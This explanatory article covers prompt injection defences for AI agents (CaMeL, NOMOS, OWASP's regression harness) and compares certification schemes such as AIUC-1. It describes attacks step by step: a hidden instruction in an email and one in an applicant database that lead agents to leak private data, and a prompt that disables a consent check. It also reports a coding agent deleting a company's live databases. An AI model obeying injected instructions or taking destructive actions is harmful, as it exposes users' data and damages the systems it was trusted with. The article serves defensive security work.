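```

Here `reader` is the second model, which has no tools. The hidden instruction can't add a step, such as deleting mail, because the program is already complete. But it can make `reader` request the latest bank message, which the search then finds. CaMeL deals with this by running the program in a special interpreter that records where each value came from. If a policy allows only the people in a conversation to receive its contents, the interpreter detects that the reply contains bank data and blocks it. It would block the reply in every run, so a tester would need only one run to check this.

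These protections make agents less useful. Yu and colleagues cite CaMeL's original results, in which the share of completed tasks fell by 3 to 32 percentage points, depending on the model, and from 84% to 77% in the main configuration. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested five models on 112 tasks that required several agents. CaMeL reduced performance by an average of 21.6 points, but by only 13.4 for the two strongest models. CaMeL is also much slower than filters or prompt changes, according to *ToolFence* (2026). On AgentDyn, agents protected by CaMeL completed no tasks.

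Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that a group of agents can be insecure even if CaMeL protects each one. They asked a coordinating agent to send someone a summary of some job applications, and hid an instruction in the applicant database. The coordinator treated the database text as data, but then put the summary into its request to a notification agent. That agent treated the whole request as instructions and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. Sending the request and the data through separate channels, much as a parameterised query does, fixed this. In 949 attacks per model, the average success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and zero with the separate channels.

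On their own, zero successes in 949 runs are compatible with a true success rate of up to 0.4%. The design is better evidence, because a reviewer can check in the code that no path leads from the data to the instructions. Malicious text can still influence which of the program's existing branches runs and put false information into a summary.

It is also unclear how well such designs carry over to other kinds of agent. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted CaMeL's main idea to agents that type commands into a computer, and attacks succeeded about as often as before. The test used a simplified version of CaMeL, so it doesn't show that the full system would fail on these agents.

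### Testing the tool layer like ordinary software

Some prompt injection flaws can go through all five steps. In August 2026, a GCVE record described one in Amazon's Strands Agents Tools, a package of ready-made tools for agents. One tool asked for a person's consent before running code, but a crafted prompt could disable this check by sending a certain setting through another tool. The check was ordinary code, and version 0.8.5 fixed the flaw.

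NOMOS, a system built by Yu and colleagues, uses a language model to turn a company's written policy into rules, then checks each tool call against those rules without a model. The rules also need testing. One policy required an agent to authenticate the user before any action, but the first version of the rule also blocked the tools that did the authentication. Simple automatic checks found structural faults of this sort in 37% of the draft rules for an airline and 13% of those for a shop.

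They also replayed recorded conversations to see which legitimate calls the rules would have blocked. In a trial domain, one rule would have refused 96% of a tool's calls in successful conversations. None of these checks depends on chance, so a programmer can fix a rule and run the same check again.

On AgentDojo's banking tasks, the rules cut the attack success rate from 46.5% to zero in 288 attacked runs. When there was no attack, the share of tasks completed fell from 79.2% to 70.8%. In eight of the attacked runs, the agent still sent the injected payment to someone the user had paid before, because the policy allowed payments to known recipients. The rules also blocked payment of a genuine bill because the account number appeared only in the bill. Both failures come from mistakes in the policy or from its limits, and they will recur in the same way until somebody changes the rule.

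### OWASP's regression harness

Developers often turn an old flaw into a regression test, which they rerun after every change to check that the flaw has not come back. OWASP's *Agent Security Regression Harness*, led by Mert Satilmaz, does this for agents. OWASP classes it as an incubator project, and its first release is version 0.1.0.

A tester writes a scenario file with the user's request, the malicious content, and the tools the agent may and may not use. The harness runs the agent and checks a record of its actions. Four checks are available so far:

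- Did the agent call a forbidden tool?
- Did it keep to the expected goal?
- Does a forbidden piece of text, such as a planted password, appear anywhere in the record?
- Did it send anything to a recipient who is not on an approved list?

The project demonstrates this with two toy agents. Both have to summarise a document that contains an instruction to send an email. The vulnerable agent calls `send_email` and fails the test, while the other ignores the instruction and passes. By default the harness only reports the result, but a company can set it to stop a release when a test fails.

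The email agent is harder to test this way because it needs `send_email` for its job. The tester could instead forbid the reference number in a fake bank message, but the test would then also fail if the agent had a good reason to read that message. The goal check relies on the agent's own record of its goal, so it is weaker evidence than a check on a tool call.

OWASP's instructions describe one verdict per run and do not mention repeated runs. If the parcel email works 5% of the time, a single run would miss the leak 95% of the time, and the tester would need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. The harness is therefore most reliable for rules in the tool layer. OWASP says the harness is meant to catch known kinds of failure before release and does not guarantee security.

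### Living with flaws that nobody can patch

The parcel email exploits a weakness that will probably remain in some form. Sinha and colleagues propose treating such a weakness as a class, like an entry in the CWE catalogue, and each specific way of exploiting it as a separate vulnerability, like a CVE. For the email agent, "text in an email can influence the model" would stay open as a class, while "a stranger can obtain bank messages" could be closed once the tool layer blocks it and a retest confirms the fix. The owner would then know which harm the fix prevents and that the underlying weakness remains.

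Sinha and colleagues point to Spectre and the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) as precedents. Internet networks use BGP to tell one another which addresses they can reach, but the protocol itself does not verify these claims. It is too deeply embedded to replace, so network operators block known attacks and add safeguards that make new ones harder. They recommend similar layers of protection for AI, and expect some disclosures to need more time and coordination.

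The precedents show that people can run important systems on top of known flaws, but prompt injection may be harder to live with than those flaws. An attacker must run code on the victim's machine to exploit Spectre and control a network to abuse BGP, but can attempt prompt injection just by sending an email. On the other hand, Sinha and colleagues note that AI systems are not yet tied to insecure designs the way the internet is tied to BGP. A company that has not yet connected an agent to its mailboxes can still decide never to give it access to bank messages.

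## What could a certificate for an AI agent attest, and for how long?

A company that buys an email agent can't easily check the supplier's claim that strangers can no longer get the agent to leak private messages. The company could order its own tests, but many buyers would rather rely on a certificate. Several schemes now offer certificates, but they certify very different things.

| Scheme | What it certifies | What the holder has to show | Does anyone test the agent? |
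|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A company's management of AI | Policies, responsibilities and reviews | No |
| STAR for AI, Level 1 | An AI service | Answers to a questionnaire | No |
| STAR for AI, Level 2 | An AI service | Security controls, to an outside auditor | Not necessarily |
| HITRUST's AI security requirements | An AI system | Security controls, including tests | Yes, the holder arranges it |
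| AIUC-1 | A particular agent | Security and safety controls, and how the agent behaves under attack | Yes, AIUC does |
| TAISE | A person | Training in AI safety | No |
| CREST's AI-Enabled Penetration Testing | A testing firm | Responsible use of AI in its own work | No |

### Certificates for companies, services and testers

ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. Limebear's *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust* says its certificates run on a three-year cycle with annual checks. The audit firm Sensiba points out that the standard does not measure whether a particular agent's safeguards work. A company could follow a careful approval procedure and still approve an agent that leaks data.

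The companies that issue these certificates are accountable to accreditation bodies. *Checklist for Document Review Report for AIMS 42006* (2026), from India's accreditation body, NABCB, requires a certifier to have an enforceable contract with each client and to take responsibility for its own decisions, including decisions to suspend a certificate or reduce what it covers.

The Cloud Security Alliance extended its STAR registry to AI in October 2025. Level 1 is a self-assessment, and providers can have software check their answers. Level 2 requires an outside audit, and Cloud Security Alliance (2025) named Microsoft and Zendesk as the first holders that November. At first, Level 2 depended on an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Providers can now also build on an ordinary information security certificate or a SOC 2 report, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security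 with STAR for AI*. In a SOC 2 report, an accountant examines a service company's controls.

The Cloud Security Alliance guidelines behind STAR for AI call for an independent assessment at least once a year, but for adversarial testing only "where applicable". A buyer therefore can't tell from a Level 2 badge alone whether anyone has tested the agent by attacking it.

Certificates for individuals are harder to judge. OWASP's *AI Exchange* advertises the "First and only AI security certification" on its home page, but the page does not describe what candidates have to do. The Cloud Security Alliance and Northeastern University offer a certificate called Trusted AI Safety Expert (TAISE), and training companies sell exams in AI red teaming. A practical exam is better evidence of skill than a multiple-choice one, as with the older exams for penetration testers.

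CREST's new accreditation covers testers who use AI, not the testing of AI. It is an optional addition to CREST's existing accreditation for penetration testing firms. Firms must show an independent assessor that they use AI responsibly, both internally and in client work (Poireault, 2026, *New CREST AI Standards to Deliver AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation*). CREST can enforce this through its complaints and disciplinary process. Poireault does not list the detailed requirements.

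CREST launched the module on 28 July 2026, and ten firms had the accreditation by 3 September (Poireault, 2026, *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation*). They are Closed Door Security, ImmuniWeb, JUMPSEC, Packetlabs, Pentesys, REDSECLABS, Risk Associates, SECNORA, Solusec and Thoropass. The accreditation is not evidence that these firms are good at testing agents, though any of them may be.

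### How AIUC-1 tests an agent

AIUC-1 comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that combines certification with insurance for AI agents. The standard has 51 requirements, which cover data policies and plans for failures as well as attacks. Limebear, who works for the certified voice company ElevenLabs, counts 130 controls under them, half of them mandatory. Certification typically takes four to eight weeks and goes as follows:

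1. The vendor chooses which agent to certify, and AIUC looks for gaps in its safeguards and policies.
2. AIUC helps the vendor close the gaps.
3. AIUC attacks the agent in its live setting. It tries prompt injection, for example, and looks for data leaks, unsafe tool calls, invented facts and harmful output.
4. An outside auditor examines the vendor's evidence that the controls are in place.
5. AIUC reviews the results and issues a certificate for 12 months.

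The first four steps follow *What is AIUC-1?* (Sigman, 2026), written by an employee of Schellman, the first accredited auditor. Limebear writes that the auditor decides whether to issue the certificate, but AIUC states that it issues the certificate itself in *Response to Consultation*, a July 2026 submission to an international body of financial regulators. The auditor's role can be fairly narrow. In *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*, BSI describes its job as auditing governance, policies, processes and operational controls.

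The AIUC-1 standard requires tests at least every three months, and a vendor that skips them can't keep its certificate valid, according to Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*. The standard sets no minimum number of tests and no passing threshold. ElevenLabs and KPMG have the same certificate, but ElevenLabs reports that its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, while KPMG (2026) reports "more than 900" for one of its AI platforms.

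We can learn little from these totals about how well the agents resist attack. If ElevenLabs' tests were spread evenly, there would be about 417 in each category. If no attack succeeded in 417 independent runs, the upper limit on the success rate would be about 0.7%. But ElevenLabs does not say how many attacks succeeded, or how many tests repeated the same attack. Limebear says certified companies receive a full breakdown of the results, so a buyer can ask to see it.

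AIUC's checks on the tool layer are easier to interpret. In its submission, AIUC gives the example of an agent that might attempt an unauthorised refund. The vendor has to show that the software accepts only approved tools, limits the rate or value of transactions and records every call. A tester then tries to get the agent to exceed its authority. If the software enforces a £50 limit, it should refuse a £500 refund whatever the model writes.

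### Why a result goes out of date

Fieldguide, a certified vendor, writes that a pass from 12 months ago is very weak evidence about an agent today, because vendors constantly update models and adjust prompts. The Gray Swan results support this: the attack success rate within 15 attempts fell from 6.5% for Claude Fable 5 to 1.0% for Fable 5.1. A certificate with the older figure would have greatly overstated the risk once the vendor switched models. The next update could instead raise the rate, and a buyer would need a new test to find out.

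A test result can also go out of date even if the agent doesn't change. In the US government's hijacking tests, a new attack written for the agent's model worked far more often than the best existing attack.

A new prompt, tool or permission changes what an attacker can reach or how they can reach it. Attack success rates against Fable 5.1 differed between types of agent, so a result for one set-up may not apply to another.

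A vendor could replace the model the day after a quarterly test and run the new one for three months before AIUC attacks it. In the meantime, AIUC-1 relies on the vendor's own checks. The vendor has to document which changes need formal approval and test those changes internally before release. A vendor that decided prompt edits need no approval could apparently make them without any test, unless the auditor objected.

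A draft requirement from HITRUST, a US body that certifies information security, calls for a security assessment before an organisation deploys a new model or significantly changes the supporting infrastructure, and at least once a year after that. The requirement does not mention changes to prompts or permissions.

AIUC's submission recommends stricter rules for reassessment than those in its own standard. The triggers for a new assessment include changes to the model, prompts, tools, permissions, memory and safety settings, as well as serious incidents and new threats. If the vendor can show that part of the system is unaffected, only the rest would need a new assessment. The NSA's scheme for keeping Orange Book ratings current worked similarly.

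Software could do some of this work by comparing an agent's permissions with the certified list every few hours, much as cloud customers check their firewall rules. Vendors can also set their agents to use one exact version of a model instead of whichever is newest, so that the model doesn't change without their knowledge. But testers still have to run a new set of attacks on each new version, because no setting shows how the model will respond to them.

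### What a certificate for the email agent could state

AIUC recommends that a record of an assessment identify the configuration, the version of the criteria, the date and scope of the tests, open findings, the person responsible and the changes that require a new assessment. A buyer also needs the attempt budget and the measured success rates. Here is what such a certificate might look like for the email agent. **All the figures are invented.**

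| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System and test dates | Email agent 2.3, 2–6 November 2026 |
| Configuration | Model version 4.1, temperature 1, system prompt 17, memory off |
| Permissions | Reads all mail except the bank folder and replies only to the sender; can't delete, forward or pay |
| Harm tested | A stranger receives text from someone else's conversation |
| How testers detected it | They planted invented reference numbers in other conversations and searched outgoing mail for them |
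| Attempt budget | 10 tries in each scenario, 3,000 runs in total |
| Known attacks | Leaks in 1 of 250 scenarios (0.4%), upper limit 1.9% |
| New attacks, written for this agent by two testers in five days | Leaks in 4 of 50 scenarios (8%), upper limit 17% |
| Pass marks, set before the test | Upper limits below 2% and 20% |
| Tool layer | Blocked all 200 forbidden requests that testers sent to it directly |
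| Not tested | Attachments, calendar invitations, messages from other agents |
| Expiry | 6 February 2027 |
| Ends earlier if | The vendor changes the model, prompt, tools, permissions or memory; a new kind of attack works; or a real leak occurs |

The upper limits use the same 5% rule. They apply to ten tries, so an attacker with a hundred could do better. They also apply only to scenarios like those in the test. The second limit is especially uncertain because two testers' ideas are not a random sample of what attackers might invent.

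It's important to report known and new attacks separately, because the new ones worked 20 times as often and a determined attacker would write new ones. Together they caused leaks in 5 of 300 scenarios, or 1.7%. That low combined figure doesn't show the difference, and a vendor could lower it further by adding more known attacks to the test.

The agent only just passes. If known attacks had caused leaks in two scenarios instead of one, the first upper limit would have been about 2.5%, and the agent would have failed. A vendor confident in its agent could pay for more scenarios to narrow the range. The vendor should not be able to repeat the test until the agent passes, so the certificate should also list earlier attempts.

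The pass marks of 2% and 20% are arbitrary, and an agent that handles medical records might need much lower ones. MLCommons, an industry group that runs AI benchmarks, has drafted a common scale for models. Its jailbreak benchmark compares how often a model responds acceptably with and without an attack, and sorts the results into five grades. If a model responds acceptably 95% of the time normally and 75% under attack, its "resilience gap" is 20 percentage points. No such scale seems to exist for agents, whose results would also depend on their tools and permissions.

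### The case for certifying agents now

Companies are already buying agents and need a way to compare them. The newsletter Resilient Cyber argues that organisations without a standard have to improvise and usually do it poorly. Its author belongs to the AIUC-1 consortium, but the argument is reasonable. Vendors spend a lot of time answering a different security questionnaire for every customer, and each customer still has to take the answers on trust.

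Insurers may create the strongest demand for certificates. *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that cyber policies have long depended on a definition of a hack, and that agents are making this definition harder to apply. *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (Salangsang, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that deleted the live databases of the company PocketOS in April. A policy written for break-ins may not clearly cover damage by a company's own agent.

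ElevenLabs says it was the first company to have an active insurance policy tied to AIUC-1. AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, told Fortune (2025) that insurance creates financial incentives to reduce risk, and that insurers can often require particular precautions. Insurance could work for agents much as the card industry's contracts did for online shops, since a business that wants cover would have to accept the insurer's conditions.

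An insurer needs more than a test result to set a price. Suppose an agent receives 1,000 malicious emails a year, each has a 0.1% chance of causing a leak, and a leak costs £20,000. The expected loss is one leak, or £20,000, a year. If the true success rate is 1%, the expected loss is £200,000. The insurer also has to estimate the number of attacks and the cost of each leak, and it has little past experience with either.

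On 19 October 2026, AIUC and the AICPA, the main US professional body for accountants, announced a joint certification, which they call the first comprehensive independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). It combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1 (The Professions Cloud, 2026, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*). This should make AIUC-1 familiar to many more buyers, but adding SOC 2 doesn't make the tests of the agent more demanding.

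### The case against

The main objection is that a certificate may reassure buyers without giving them evidence. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, notes that the vendor chooses the auditor and decides which agent, tools and data the certificate covers. AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, helps vendors prepare, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes possible. Zeltser compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them.

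AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, since AIUC would lose money directly on claims against certified agents. The strength of this argument depends on how much of the risk AIUC carries. According to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026), AIUC earns commission on policies from a partner insurer and does not bear the full risk itself. If so, the partner insurer has a stronger reason than AIUC to want strict tests, but it does not run them. Mindgard sells AI security testing, so it has its own interest in this dispute.

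Narrow scope could also mislead buyers. ElevenLabs says agents built on its platform start up to 75% of the way to certification, and Limebear reports that one customer certified its agent in four weeks, with under two hours of engineering time to configure the tests. That speed may mean the platform's safeguards are good or the certificate doesn't require much, and a buyer who has seen only the badge can't tell which. The buyer must also check that the certificate covers the customer's agent and not just the platform.

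Supporters can answer that an imperfect test is better than a questionnaire. Even Zeltser considers an AIUC-1 report useful evidence that someone tested controls specific to agents, and advises buyers to find out which version the audit covered and to ask for the latest quarterly results. AIUC discloses its commercial interest and says that certificates should never replace a buyer's own judgement. It also warns that relying on a few testing methods could create "correlated false confidence", because many companies would miss the same weakness.

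There is a strong case for certifying the tool layer now, because its test results are repeatable. For the model's behaviour, buyers would learn more from a dated report with success rates than from a certificate. The BuggyCart trial showed how much the tests behind equally valid certificates can differ. AIUC could answer much of this objection by publishing its pass marks and each certified agent's results, and by letting an independent laboratory repeat a sample of its tests.
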